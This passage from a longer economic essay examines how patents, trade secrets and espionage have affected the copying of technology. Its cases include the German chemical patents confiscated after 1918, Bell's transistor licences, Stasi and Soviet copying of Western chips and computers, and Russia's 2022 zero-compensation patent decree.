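The register may be more useful as evidence in court than as a measure of what TSMC knows. A dated entry helps show that the company took the reasonable steps the law requires and had identified the information before an employee left with it. According to Lee, in *TSMC to market system to manage trade secrets, its lawyer says*, a Reuters report from August 2025, 20 other Taiwanese companies had adopted the system and TSMC planned to market it in Europe and the United States. But good records don't prevent leaks. Earlier that month, TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Leak Case* (2025) described how an alleged leak of the company's 2-nanometre technology had drawn attention to its safeguards.

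Where TSMC applies for patents may be better evidence of what it expects from the law, because applications cost money. In 2025 it was the top Taiwanese applicant in Taiwan for the tenth year running, with 1,485 applications, according to TIPLO's *TIPO releases statistics of top 100 patent filers for 2025* (2026). Abroad it concentrates on the United States, and ip fray reports a notable decline in its filings in China in recent years. A company that relied on Chinese patents to stop Chinese copying would probably not cut back there. But TSMC may have decided that its most serious competitors are elsewhere, or that the applications weren't worth the expense.

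TSMC's statements deserve more caution than its filings. The company publishes the register's totals in reports meant partly for investors, and the Reuters report relied on its associate general counsel, who was describing a system that TSMC hoped to market. Its lawyers also have reason to stress how carefully it guards its secrets, because admitting carelessness would weaken its claims in court.

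### When the copier is a state

The managers in the Yale and Carnegie Mellon surveys were thinking about commercial rivals, most of which had to obey the same courts. Some of the protections they valued would matter much less against a government. Lead time lets the first seller charge high prices until competitors arrive, but a government that wants a secure domestic supply loses little if it arrives after those profits are gone. Good sales and service keep customers who are free to leave, but a state can tell its companies what to buy. Neither survey asked separately about dependence on a software platform such as Nvidia's CUDA, so the ratings don't measure how much protection it gives.

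The answers on secrecy are harder to interpret. A manager who credits secrecy with protecting more than half of a company's new processes has not said whether that protection came from trade secret law or from physical security, such as locked doors.

Levin and colleagues also asked executives how much time and money a competitor would need to duplicate an innovation. These estimates had almost no relationship to the ratings for lead time, so a high rating doesn't mean that copying is slow. A company can make a good profit from being first even if copies appear soon afterwards.

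In 57 of 129 industries, the typical executive thought that copying a major new patented product would take more than three years or could not be done in time to matter. Without a patent, this was true in only 15 industries. For major new processes, the numbers were 53 with a patent and 23 without. Patents therefore seemed to cause real delays, especially for products, but only for competitors that respected them. A state that ignored them at home would face something closer to the shorter, unpatented times. It might even copy faster than that, because patents describe the invention. Depending on the type of innovation, executives in 2 to 14 industries thought that a patent made copying cheaper or faster.

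Levin and colleagues give no separate imitation times for chips, but they found that in electronics, a patent on a major new product raised the cost of imitation by 7 to 15 percentage points of what the innovator had spent on research. If a chip cost $1 billion to develop and a rival could match it for $600 million without a patent in the way, a patent would raise the rival's cost to between $670 million and $750 million. For drugs, the increase was 40 points. Executives who dealt with guided missiles thought that patents gave little protection and that copying was very expensive anyway, which Levin and colleagues attributed to the product's complexity. An advanced accelerator is probably more like a missile than a drug in this respect.

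The executives also rated ways of learning about a competitor's new process. On average across all industries, they rated independent research highest, at 4.8 out of 7, and licensing second, at 4.6. Hiring the competitor's research staff scored 4.0 and reading its patents 3.9. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, hiring should have scored much higher, although it did come first, at 5.1, in a group of 43 industries. A state that ignores foreign rights can still do research, recruit engineers and read patents, but fewer companies may be willing to license their technology to it.

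Congress was considering a bill to press foreign governments to protect American intellectual property when Levin and colleagues were writing. They doubted that a general campaign for such protection was worth the diplomatic effort, because in most industries the laws would hardly affect competition. They made an exception for industries such as drugs, where patents worked and companies had no good substitute for them.

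## Statistical studies of suspended patents, open licences and industrial espionage

Levin and colleagues asked executives to imagine competition without patents. Economists have also measured what happened in the few cases where a government took patents away, a company opened its own patents to rivals, or spies passed on secrets in bulk. Most of these studies measured new inventions or productivity rather than successful copies, so their estimates don't convert directly into years of delay. But they give a better idea than opinions can of how much and how soon a follower gains when protection disappears.

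### German chemical patents in American hands

Before the First World War, German companies dominated the American market for synthetic organic chemicals such as dyes and drugs. Between 1900 and 1910 they received 70% of the American patents for synthetic organic compounds. In October 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let American companies use enemy-owned patents if this would help the war effort. A week before the armistice of November 1918, Congress confiscated all enemy-owned patents. The Chemical Foundation, acting for the government, then licensed the chemical patents to American companies at below-market rates until 1926, mostly between 1919 and 1922. It licensed 727 of the more than 4,500 it had.

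Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, tested how this affected American invention. The US patent office sorts inventions into narrow subclasses, and 336 of the 7,248 subclasses in their data contained at least one licensed patent. Moser and Voena counted the patents American inventors obtained in each subclass from 1875 to 1939, then compared the change after 1918 in the 336 licensed subclasses with the change in the others. Tariffs and better scientific training also helped American chemists in these years, but in both groups of subclasses, so the comparison should largely remove their effect.

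American inventors obtained about 0.15 more patents a year in a licensed subclass than the comparison would predict, an increase of nearly 25% on the average of 0.62. Other versions of the calculation give increases of 8% to 40%. The 8% estimate counts each patent only in its main subclass and is too imprecise to rule out no effect, although each additional licence still made a clear difference in that version.

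The main threat to the result is that American companies chose which patents to license. If they picked fields in which American chemistry was about to grow rapidly anyway, the estimate would overstate the effect of the licences. But companies mostly took licences where American inventors were weak. Before the Act, Americans had 50% of the patents in the subclasses that companies chose, compared with 85% across all the subclasses in which licences were available. Moser and Voena also estimated the effect using the number of patents on offer, which the companies did not choose, and found an effect per licence about four times as large.

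The war had also kept German competitors out of the American market, which might have helped Americans most in the fields that Germans had dominated. But German inventors soon returned, and their American patents in these classes rose from 32 in 1919 to 353 in 1930, compared with 259 in 1911. French inventors, who could not take licences under the Act, showed no gain in the licensed fields.

### Why American chemists took so long

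The extra patents first appeared in significant numbers in 1927, and the full effect came only in 1931. The patent office took about three years to grant an application, so American chemists must have begun applying in much larger numbers around 1928, six to nine years after most of the licences. The increase was above 40% in the 1930s.

This is how long it took American companies to start inventing more. They could probably copy German products sooner, but copying also went badly at first. Du Pont's first batches of indigo, a blue dye, came out green, and by late 1919 American dye companies could make only about a hundred more dyes than before the war.

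German companies had deliberately left things out of their patents. BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and explosives, gave detailed temperatures and pressures but avoided specifics about the catalysts. American companies took nearly a decade to replicate the process. *Patents, patriotism, and skilled in the art* (Steen, 2001) examines a lawsuit over the confiscated patents that included a practical test. In 1923 Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, tried and failed to make the gout drug cincophen by following the German patent, which should have been enough for a skilled chemist.

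Secrets missing from the patents can't explain the whole delay, because some companies had much more than the patents. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's American production machinery as well as its patents, but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else knew how to run the machines. In November 1916, Du Pont made a deal with Levinstein, a British company that had bought a confiscated German dye plant in Britain. Levinstein shared its secrets for making indigo, but Du Pont still needed several years of experiments.

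These stories suggest that missing know-how was the explanation, but they come from histories of companies that struggled, and Moser and Voena had no comparable group of companies that kept their German staff. The companies were also short of money. In the recession of 1920, Du Pont cut the payroll of its dye research team from 565 to 217 within about six months, and the remaining chemists washed their own dishes.

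Moser and Voena also compared Du Pont's gains from its own licences with its gains from other companies' licences. Du Pont obtained about 0.095 extra patents a year in subclasses where it held a licence, and about 0.023 where only other companies did. If the main benefit had come from removing a legal threat across the whole field, or from a better supply of trained chemists, the two figures should have been closer. The difference suggests that companies learned by making the product. But Du Pont may have taken licences in fields where it already planned to work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main one.

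Chip patents probably block less than these chemical patents did. Executives in the Yale survey rated patents far more effective for drugs than for semiconductors, so a state that cancels foreign chip patents would probably benefit less than American chemists did. The know-how problem is likely to be worse for chips, because making an advanced chip takes so many steps.

### Bell's transistor licences

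Bell Labs, owned by the telephone monopoly AT&T, invented the transistor, the switch and amplifier from which all modern chips are built, in 1947. AT&T was soon fighting a government antitrust suit that aimed to break it up, and its managers did not want to draw attention to their market power by charging high prices. In 1952 they began offering transistor licences on standard terms. A company paid $25,000 in advance, which counted towards later royalties, and had to make its own patents available to Bell at a fair price.

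In April 1952 Bell also held a nine-day symposium on how to make transistors, attended by more than 100 representatives of almost 40 companies. It included a tour of a transistor factory in Allentown, according to *Breakthrough Technologies* (Hoeren, Guadagno and Wunsch-Vincent, 2015). Bell published the proceedings, which engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's Cookbook". By agreement with the military, Bell restricted the licences to NATO countries, although Sony had one by 1954.

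The cookbook was incomplete. John Saby, a transistor inventor at General Electric, later recalled that Bell's Gordon Teal published papers on growing the necessary crystals but left out many of the details others needed to grow them. Texas Instruments solved this problem by hiring Teal.

Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, used patent citations (references in new patents to earlier ones) to measure how much other companies built on the transistor after 1952. They matched 72 of Bell's transistor patents with about 2,300 patents from other companies that had the same publication year, technical field and number of earlier citations. After the licensing began, the transistor patents gained extra citations equal to about 135% of the number the matched patents were receiving.

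Engineers had been able to read Bell's two main transistor patents since 1950 and 1951. In 1952 they gained permission to use the patents and a chance to learn from the people who had written them. Nagler and colleagues tried to separate the effects of permission and teaching by checking which companies had sent staff to Bell's symposia. Citations by those companies rose by about six times their normal level, while citations by all other companies roughly doubled. But few companies had attended, so the others still accounted for two-thirds of the total increase, and companies that had neither attended nor taken one of the first licences accounted for 60%.

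Teaching in person therefore wasn't necessary for most of this invention, although it probably helped. The companies that attended had chosen to come, or Bell had chosen them, so they might have invented more than the others anyway. Companies that didn't attend also learned some of what was taught from the published proceedings. An inventor who cites a transistor patent doesn't necessarily know how to make a transistor. Over 40% of the extra citations came from a different technical field from the patent they cited, and some of those inventors may have bought transistors and designed products around them.

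Nagler and colleagues concede that no other patent is a good match for an invention as important as the transistor. As a check, they compared citations to the same transistor patents from inside and outside telecommunications. The increase came from outside, which makes sense because competitors could hardly enter the telephone equipment market, which Bell still controlled. They also can't tell whether the licences produced additional inventions or only made them happen sooner, though getting them sooner would be enough to help a country trying to catch up.

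### The decree of 1956

AT&T settled the antitrust suit in January 1956. The company was not broken up, but it had to license all its existing patents without royalties and later ones at reasonable rates. Citations to the transistor patents did not rise further when the royalties ended, evidently because companies had cared much more about getting access than about the fee, which had never been high.

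The decree also freed thousands of Bell patents unrelated to transistors, for which Bell held no symposium. A 2017 working paper by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues reported that inventions building on Bell's patents increased by 17%, mainly because of young and small companies. The published version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications. Within telecommunications, free patents were of little use to competitors who had nobody to sell to; in Teece's terms, Bell still owned the complementary assets.

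Nagler and colleagues repeated the analysis of the decree without the transistor patents and also got about 17%. The effect in 1952 was eight times as large. Some of the difference may come from Bell's teaching, but the transistor was also far more useful than the average invention Bell patented, and no calculation so far has separated the two. The 17% is the best guide from Bell to what patents do on their own, because the decree changed little besides the legal position. However, it comes from American companies that could hire each other's engineers and buy whatever equipment they needed. Bell's behaviour in 1952 is further from the present situation, since Bell expected to profit from other companies' improvements and no leading foundry now runs courses for its Chinese competitors.

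Hoeren and colleagues describe how rarely early American chip companies used the law to stop copying. Texas Instruments and Fairchild, which both claimed to have invented the integrated circuit, sued each other in the mid-1960s, then settled in 1966 and agreed not to dispute each other's patents for ten years. In 1977 the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, observed that chip companies could copy each other rapidly. It attributed this to engineers moving between companies and to most companies' reluctance to sue over patents or trade secrets. The regulator had no comparison group, but the two conditions it named resemble those in a country that ignores foreign intellectual property rights and recruits foreign engineers.

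Japan is an early example of a government that weakened foreign chip patents without abolishing them. In the early 1960s it refused to let Texas Instruments set up a wholly owned Japanese subsidiary, and its patent office delayed the company's integrated circuit patent for decades. In 1968, after five years of negotiation, Texas Instruments accepted a joint venture with Sony and agreed to license its integrated circuit patents to every Japanese company. Japan's share of world chip shipments rose from 5% in 1976 to 40% in 1990. Foreign patents didn't prevent Japan from catching up, but its patent policy was not the only reason it did. The government also financed joint research and kept out foreign factories, and banks lent to chip companies through years of poor returns.

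### East Germany's informants

East Germany could not license most of what it wanted, because Western governments restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. Its security ministry, the Stasi, instead collected the technology through informants in the West. Many were mid-ranking engineers and scientists, including one at Texas Instruments.

The Stasi recorded each delivery in a database that survived the collapse of the regime by luck. It lists 189,725 items received between 1970 and 1989, with the date, the informant's code name and keywords describing the contents. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the database to test whether East German industries that received more intelligence caught up faster with the same industries in West Germany. They measured total factor productivity, or how much an industry produces from a given amount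 of labour and capital. They controlled for research in both countries and for how far behind each East German industry had started.

Without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been an estimated 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. If it was 30% of the West German level, for example, it would have been 26%. A few high-quality pieces of stolen information produced most of the benefit, and industries already close to West German standards gained the most.

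Glitz and Meyersson's method could mislead if East German planners sent both spies and investment to the same favoured industries. To address this, they looked separately at intelligence from informants already in place at the start of the period, and at what happened when an informant suddenly stopped reporting. Their 2017 discussion paper reports that both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the main one. As expected, the spying had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries. A remaining problem is that productivity is hard to measure in an economy where the state sets prices.

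The overall effect also changed a lot between versions. In the 2017 paper, the average gap in 1989 was 189%, and it would have been only 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage, a much smaller difference than the published figure implies. In electronics, however, the gap would have been 562% without espionage instead of 416%. Spying evidently helped this industry a great deal, but West German electronics companies still got at least four times as much output from the same labour and capital.

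Glitz and Meyersson also found that industries that received more stolen information did less research of their own, as measured by patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis had argued that the programme ultimately failed because it replaced research East Germany needed and because secrecy hampered its scientists. Glitz and Meyersson consider it a success because they found that the intelligence as a whole raised productivity. Their measure ends in 1989, so it could miss damage to research that would have taken longer to appear.

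This is the only historical study here in which the follower was under an embargo, as China is now. Western trade secret law didn't restrain East Germany at home, so the estimate measures the value of the secrets and is little help in judging the value of the law. West German police and courts may have deterred some potential informants, but the database can't be used to measure that effect because it lists only the information that arrived.

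### Thefts from American companies since 1995

Kao and Tadepalli's *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (2026) examines how more recent cases affected the victims. It covers 164 publicly known incidents of espionage against American companies from 1995 to 2024, drawn from prosecutions and disclosed computer intrusions. China was the beneficiary in 80% of them. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending were both about 40% lower than would be expected from a comparison with other companies.

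Kao and Tadepalli found no such decline at companies where the attempted theft failed. At the paint company Valspar, for instance, a technical director downloaded trade secrets to take to a new job in Shanghai, but the authorities arrested the director before the files reached anyone. If spies tended to pick companies that were about to decline, the companies where the theft failed should have declined too.

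A 40% loss of revenue is surprisingly large for companies that often sell many products. Investigators and victims are more likely to pursue a theft that did serious damage, so the known cases may be worse than the typical one. Kao and Tadepalli did find that the revenue losses were concentrated in cases where the company had claimed high losses.

The thieves' gains are harder to find. American exports in the affected industries fell by 40% over ten years and world exports by 10%, but China did not noticeably gain market share. Kao and Tadepalli are less confident about these figures, because Chinese exports also rose in industries where the spying had failed. Export figures would also exclude a Chinese company's sales to customers at home, and a government trying to replace foreign chips would want stolen technology used for those sales.

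The incidents cover every kind of industry and include the theft of a sprinkler manufacturer's pricing strategy. The damage was greatest in industries that spend relatively little on research, where an old secret stays valuable longer. Chip companies spend heavily on research and replace their products every few years, so the average result probably overstates the damage from a similar theft at Nvidia or TSMC.

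### Learning by making chips

A chip factory's costs fall as its engineers find and fix the causes of defects. Economists call this learning by doing, and the need for it would slow a follower down even if the follower could use every patent and trade secret. The length of the delay depends on whether a company can learn from other companies' production as well as its own.

A 1994 study by the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow provides the best-known estimate for chips. As Moser and Voena summarise it, companies learned more than three times as much from their own production as from other companies. That is close to the fourfold difference between Du Pont's own licences and other companies' licences, although the chip result is about production and the Du Pont result is about patents.

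Even if a company learns three times as much from each of its own wafers as from a competitor's, a small follower can still learn a lot from its competitors. A company that makes 10,000 wafers a month while its competitors make 300,000 would learn ten times as much from their production as from its own. But that knowledge has to reach the company, for example through engineers who change jobs or equipment makers who serve both sides. Export controls now block some of those routes to China, so an estimate from an industry with fewer barriers probably exaggerates what a Chinese factory can learn from TSMC.

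It is also hard to tell whether experience is what makes costs fall, because a factory that has made more chips has usually had more time to buy better machines and do more research. The chips of the early 1990s were also much simpler than an AI accelerator, so a new chipmaker today has more to learn before it can produce any working chips.

### Where the studies agree and clash

Followers gained most when they already had relevant experience. The East German industries closest to West German standards benefited most from stolen information, and Du Pont learned more from the patents it used itself. Both findings fit the earlier example of the thousand manufacturing steps, in which a leak helped a close competitor far more than a beginner.

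Experience may also explain why American chemists took six to nine years to respond to their licences while electronics companies responded to Bell's almost immediately. Bell's licensees had teachers, but some transistor makers had also nearly caught up with Bell already. Hoeren and colleagues report that Philips made a working transistor within a week of Bell's announcement, and that two German physicists working in France applied for a patent on their own transistor in August 1948. American dye companies in 1919 were decades behind their German competitors. A Chinese design company that already sells competitive phone processors is in a similar position to Philips, while a Chinese company trying to build its first EUV lithography machine is closer to where Du Pont was when it started making indigo.

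The evidence conflicts more seriously on how copying affects domestic research. American companies invented more after they gained access to German or Bell patents, but East German industries did less research as they received more stolen information. One possible reason is that American companies could patent and sell their improvements, while East German factories had little to gain from improving on what the Stasi delivered. Chinese chip companies compete with one another and can patent their own inventions, so they may respond more as the Americans did, though a state company funded regardless of results might not.

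The value of stolen secrets is also in dispute. Glitz and Meyersson found a clear benefit to the country that stole them, while Kao and Tadepalli found large losses for the victims but no visible benefit to China. Both could be right, because the first study measured domestic productivity and the second measured exports. If so, espionage would help a country supply itself long before it helped the country win customers abroad.

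## The Soviet bloc and Russia as copiers of foreign chips

From the early 1960s until its collapse, the Soviet Union copied Western chips and computers at little risk from foreign patents or trade secret law, as long as the copies stayed inside the country. Its planners could order engineers to copy a design, send spies for the documents and assign whole factories to the work. The results give some idea of how hard copying is without legal limits, although an embargo and a planned economy also hindered the work.

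### A copied Texas Instruments circuit

The Soviet effort centred on Zelenograd, a city near Moscow. According to Asia Times, Nikita Khrushchev developed it at the suggestion of Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two American engineers who had belonged to the Rosenberg spy ring. At around the same time, the Soviet engineer Boris Malin came home from a year of study in Pennsylvania with an SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits sold in the United States. CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) quotes the historian Chris Miller's account of how Alexander Shokin, who ran Soviet microelectronics, gave Malin and other engineers three months to copy the chip exactly.

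The engineers opened the package, copied the pattern of transistors and resistors, and studied the structure of each region under a microscope. They turned the results into working drawings. But the drawings did not show how to make the chip, so they had to learn the more than 300 operations involved from scratch. About 250 people worked on the problem. Pilot production took from 1962 to 1965 to set up, and a factory in Fryazino began real production only in 1969, seven years after Texas Instruments started mass production.

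The Soviet series eventually included eleven chips with no Texas Instruments equivalent, so the engineers had learned to do more than copy one design. But by 1970, several Soviet factories could make a newer and much more useful type of circuit. Fryazino kept making the old series until 1991.

### Why the Soviet Union chose IBM

In the mid-1960s, the many models of Soviet computer could not run each other's programs. In 1964 IBM had announced the System/360, a family of computers of different power that all ran the same software. In January 1967 a Soviet commission recommended adopting IBM's architecture, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, by the former chief designer V. V. Przhijalkovskiy. The architecture is the set of instructions and data formats that programs rely on, so a computer that reproduced it could run IBM's software.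 The Soviet Union badly needed software. The commission's chairman, A. A. Dorodnitsin, said in 1969 that the country's stock was about where America's had been in 1960.

Some officials preferred similar computers from Britain's ICL or Germany's Siemens, which might have come with a licence and technical help. V. K. Levin, who led the preliminary design, recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that the licence talks failed, partly because the government did not provide the foreign currency in time. IBM's manuals, by contrast, were on sale in Soviet bookshops. Levin claims that IBM did not object to the copies, because they hurt its European competitors in a market that the American embargo had closed to IBM. But Levin had helped choose IBM, and he cites no evidence from the company.

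The official decision to begin copying dates from December 1969. But Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reported that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked it around 1964. Serial production began in 1972, so the copying took three to eight years, depending on whether one counts from the official decision or the reported leak.

Patents had some influence on the project. Przhijalkovskiy says that an architecture cannot be patented and that the designers made sure their computers were clear of foreign patents, which allowed exports to some Western countries. The exception was the "Logika-2" family of chips, which closely followed a Texas Instruments design. The government apparently took care over foreign patents when it hoped to sell abroad, even though it had no need to respect them at home.

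### From IBM's design to a working computer

The Soviet Union and its allies called the new computers Ryad. A Soviet planning official hinted that 12,000 to 15,000 of them would be available in 1971–75. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) estimated that the bloc built about 1,700. They had only about a quarter of the planned memory, and a shortage of usable chips held up production. IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360 computers by 1970, according to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979).

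The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) reports that the first circuit diagrams for the Logika-2 chip family were identical to those of Texas Instruments, but that Soviet factories had trouble producing the design. Later versions had an extra transistor to reach the speed of the basic American chips, which American manufacturers had achieved by adding gold to precisely chosen parts of the chip. The CIA thought Soviet masking and diffusion techniques were five to seven years behind American ones.

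IBM's software was harder to transfer than the planners had expected. Its microcode, the lowest level of instructions, was practically useless because the Soviet circuits ran at different speeds. Western experts judged that duplicating IBM's operating systems took about as long as IBM had taken to write them. The hardware differences slowed the work, managers had trouble motivating young programmers to translate someone else's code, and testing such a large system was hard to learn from books.

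The published literature could also mislead Soviet designers. One of the larger Ryad models used 12-layer circuit boards, probably because Western articles had praised multilayer boards. American designers typically used no more than four layers for a similar number of components, having found that too many of the complicated boards were defective. The Soviet designers may not have noticed that the Americans had lost their enthusiasm for boards with many layers.

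East Germany made the most faithful copy. Its engineers took apart an IBM computer and measured and analysed the parts. Reaching production prototypes took at least 7,000 person-years of work by scientists and engineers. The copy was reliable, ran an unmodified IBM operating system, and contained some Western components.

### How far behind the copies were

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared the dates of American products and their Soviet equivalents. The table adds the Texas Instruments circuit from CPU Shack's account.

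| Original | Soviet or allied copy | Years behind |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments SN-51 circuits | 110 series | 7 |
| IBM System/360 and System/370 | Ryad-1 and Ryad-2 | 7–8 |
| DEC PDP-11 minicomputers | SM-4 | 4–5 |
| AMD 2901 processor chip | K1804 | 6 |
| Motorola 10800 processor chip | K1800 | 7 |
| Intel 8086 microprocessor | K1810 | 6 |

The CIA estimated that a Soviet team needed one to four years to reverse engineer a microprocessor. At least two years of a six-year lag therefore came from something else, such as a late start or production problems.

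These dates also understate the Soviet lag. For mainframe computers, the CIA thought that allowing for quantity, quality and value for money would add about four years. Companies outside the Communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA had only fragmentary information on Soviet production but suspected that it was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Such low output probably also slowed learning by doing.

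Soviet designers worked around some of their factories' weaknesses, often by dividing a processor among several simpler chips, even in types of circuit where Western companies considered this inefficient. The resulting computers were larger and less reliable, but the factories could make them.

### What the military gained

Copying served the armed forces much better than it served the civilian economy. *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (Gates, 1985), sent by the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, accompanied an American government paper on how the Soviet military acquired Western technology. The paper reported that Soviet collectors obtained more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 technical documents from 1976 to 1980. The Soviet copy of Intel's 8080A microprocessor had a similar part number, to avoid confusion. Copies of Texas Instruments circuits had been in Soviet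 weapons since the mid-1970s.

Some of these acquisitions saved a lot of time. The Soviets estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved them five years of development. A stolen or diverted machine for testing memory chips saved several hundred person-years of engineering work.

A declassified CIA text from the 1980s puts the Soviet lag in microelectronics at about five years, down from ten in the mid-1970s, with a smaller lag in military uses. It attributes the narrowing to thousands of pieces of Western manufacturing equipment. The CIA's secret assessment of March 1985 gives similar figures for chips but predicts that the American lead would grow. The more alarming documents were meant to persuade people to tighten controls, and they exaggerate in places. For example, the declassified text calls every Soviet integrated circuit a copy of an American design, but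 an American company that examined one Soviet processor in 1978 found evidence of original design.

Military buyers could also tolerate poor chips. Soviet intercontinental missiles carried three computers where the American Minuteman carried one. Individual computers failed in test flights, but the CIA knew of no test that had failed because of the computer system as a whole. The Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important low-volume projects, but it had no equivalent of the American Cray-1 supercomputer, and the CIA thought this had seriously affected work such as ballistic missile defence.

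### East Germany's one-megabit chip

In 1986 the East German leadership commissioned a research centre in Dresden to work with the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena on a memory chip that could store a million bits. Microelectronics received about 7% of the country's industrial investment between 1986 and 1990, according to *Kombinat Mikroelektronik Erfurt*. That figure covers the whole sector, so this chip accounted for only part of it, but the research still cost billions, according to the DDR Museum's *GDR 1 megabit memory chip*.

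East Germany could not have made the chip alone. The journalist Enno Park writes that it bought computers, equipment and ceramic chip packages from Western suppliers, including the West German company Heraeus, through countries such as India and Vietnam. The original plan was to use Toshiba's design, as Siemens had done under licence, but to have the Stasi obtain the documents without one. The Stasi did obtain them, but Park dismisses as a rumour the common story that the finished chip was a copy of Toshiba's.

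The developers presented the chip, called the U61000, to the East German leader, Erich Honecker, at a public ceremony on 12 September 1988. According to the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C*, some employees had swapped the original for a similar part shortly beforehand, and one of them still has the original.

Toshiba had been mass-producing its equivalent for two years by then. East Germany was further behind than that gap suggests, since Dresden made the chip only in small quantities and each one would have cost about 100 times as much as Toshiba's. *Die chance genutzt* (Edwards, 2009) estimates that East German chip technology was five to ten years behind when the Berlin Wall fell. That fits the estimate that East German electronics remained far less productive than West Germany's even with the help of espionage.

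East Germany wanted the chip partly to keep its machinery exports competitive, but it would have struggled to recover the chip's cost from customers who could buy machines with Japanese chips instead.

### Other reasons for the lag

These countries had many other problems, so none of this proves that intellectual property is irrelevant. The United States and its NATO allies had long banned exports of advanced computers to the Soviet Union, and Time magazine reported that Washington had blocked the sale of a $13 million machine. Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US* reports that the CIA also arranged for many of the American chips that reached Zelenograd to be faulty. Miller, interviewed there, points to the huge American civilian market, which had no Soviet equivalent.

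The embargo was not the only obstacle. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, an older technology that stored data on magnetic wires. The deal included enough documentation to build more factories. The plant could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5% of its capacity for that period. The Soviet Union had both permission and instructions in this case, but it lacked a suitable supplier of metals. The CIA's source blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals, rather than the Japanese equipment, for the low output.

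The CIA thought that some Western makers of IBM-compatible computers reproduced IBM's logic more closely than the Ryad designers did. These companies had no national spy service collecting documents for them, but they had better components and customers who could buy from competitors.

The planned economy gave Soviet managers little reason to take risks with a new product. They had to meet production quotas, often at the expense of quality. Design institutes sometimes designed products that factories couldn't make, and secrecy kept engineers from learning what other Soviet engineers had already done. Goodman adds that travel restrictions cut Soviet specialists off from foreign colleagues, and that Soviet computer makers provided so little support that customers had to maintain the machines themselves.

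The lag also began before the large-scale copying. In 1951 the Soviet Union had the first working stored-program computer in continental Europe, close to the state of the art, but by the mid-1960s the American lead was overwhelming. The Ural-10 series, the Soviet Union's own attempt at a family of compatible computers, probably produced no more than 1,000 machines between 1965 and 1972. In the first five years of the Ryad programme that followed, which copied IBM, Soviet factories alone built almost 1,400. Copying IBM may therefore have been better than continuing with Soviet designs, although Ryad also received far more money and staff.

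Western secrecy probably slowed the copiers. In its 1980 report, the CIA judged that IBM's public and proprietary documents had helped the Ryad designers more than the IBM computers they obtained. IBM was also moving parts of its operating systems into proprietary microcode, and the CIA expected the bloc to respond with more spying on the company. According to the paper that Gates circulated, Soviet collectors satisfied only about a third of the military industry's requests each year. Western company security, counterintelligence and export controls all contributed to this shortfall, and the paper does not separate their effects from those of trade secret law.

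So the freedom to copy was not enough, but a richer country with better factories might have copied more successfully. The same paper gives a reason to expect copying to become harder for anyone. Chips were beginning to have hundreds of thousands of connections, and a copier would have to trace them, understand how they worked together and master the manufacturing process.

### Russia's zero-compensation decree

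Russia has recently gone back to weakening foreign patents by decree. Article 1360 of its civil code has long allowed the government to authorise the use of a patent without the owner's consent in cases of extreme need, such as national defence. Under rules from October 2021, the user owed the owner 0.5% of the resulting revenue. On 6 March 2022, shortly after the invasion of Ukraine, Decree No. 299 cut this to zero for owners from countries that Russia considers "unfriendly". According to the translation in the National Law Review, this covers owners who are citizens of such a country or registered there, and those who mainly do business or make their profits there.

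Sojuzpatent's *Government-Authorized Use of Patents in Russia* (2022) points out that the government still has to authorise each use, though many commentators took the decree as the end of patent protection in Russia. The old compensation rate was already very low. A Russian company with $100 million in sales from a foreign invention would have owed $500,000, so the decree saves it half a percent of that revenue.

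If patents were holding back Russian chipmakers before 2022, the government could have removed that obstacle cheaply by letting them use patented inventions without the owners' consent. *Russian Decree Undermines Value of Certain Patents* (Morgan Lewis, April 2022) reports that the government had used this power only twice, both times for medicines during the COVID-19 pandemic. The power is well suited to medicines because a competent manufacturer may need little more than permission to make them. However, chipmakers may have had no need to ask for permission if the foreign company had never patented the invention in Russia or was unlikely to sue there.

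The decree covers patents, utility models (a simpler kind of patent) and designs, but not trade secrets. It also doesn't help a Russian company that needs a foreign foundry to make its processor.

A second measure from March 2022 may matter more to Russian chip buyers. According to Ercoli (2022), it lets the government exclude whole groups of products from intellectual property protection. Russia has used it to tolerate parallel imports, which are genuine goods that traders bring in without the rights owner's consent. Buyers can get foreign processors this way without Russia having to make them, though traders still have to evade export controls.

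## The record of patent suits and import bans

A government that tolerates copying may not need a decree like Russia's. A patent doesn't stop copying until its owner has found the infringement, chosen a country to sue in, proved the case, won an order and had it enforced. If a Chinese company makes a chip for Chinese customers, an American or European patent owner could fail at any of these steps.

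### Finding the infringement and choosing a country

Suppose an American company suspects that a Chinese accelerator contains one of its patented circuits and was made using its patented method of cleaning wafers. It can buy the accelerator and pay a laboratory to slice it open and photograph the circuits under an electron microscope, which will show whether the patented one is there. But the cleaning may have left no trace on the chip, so the company may never find out whether the factory used its method. If the Chinese company keeps all its accelerators for its own data centres, the American company will not be able to check the circuit either.

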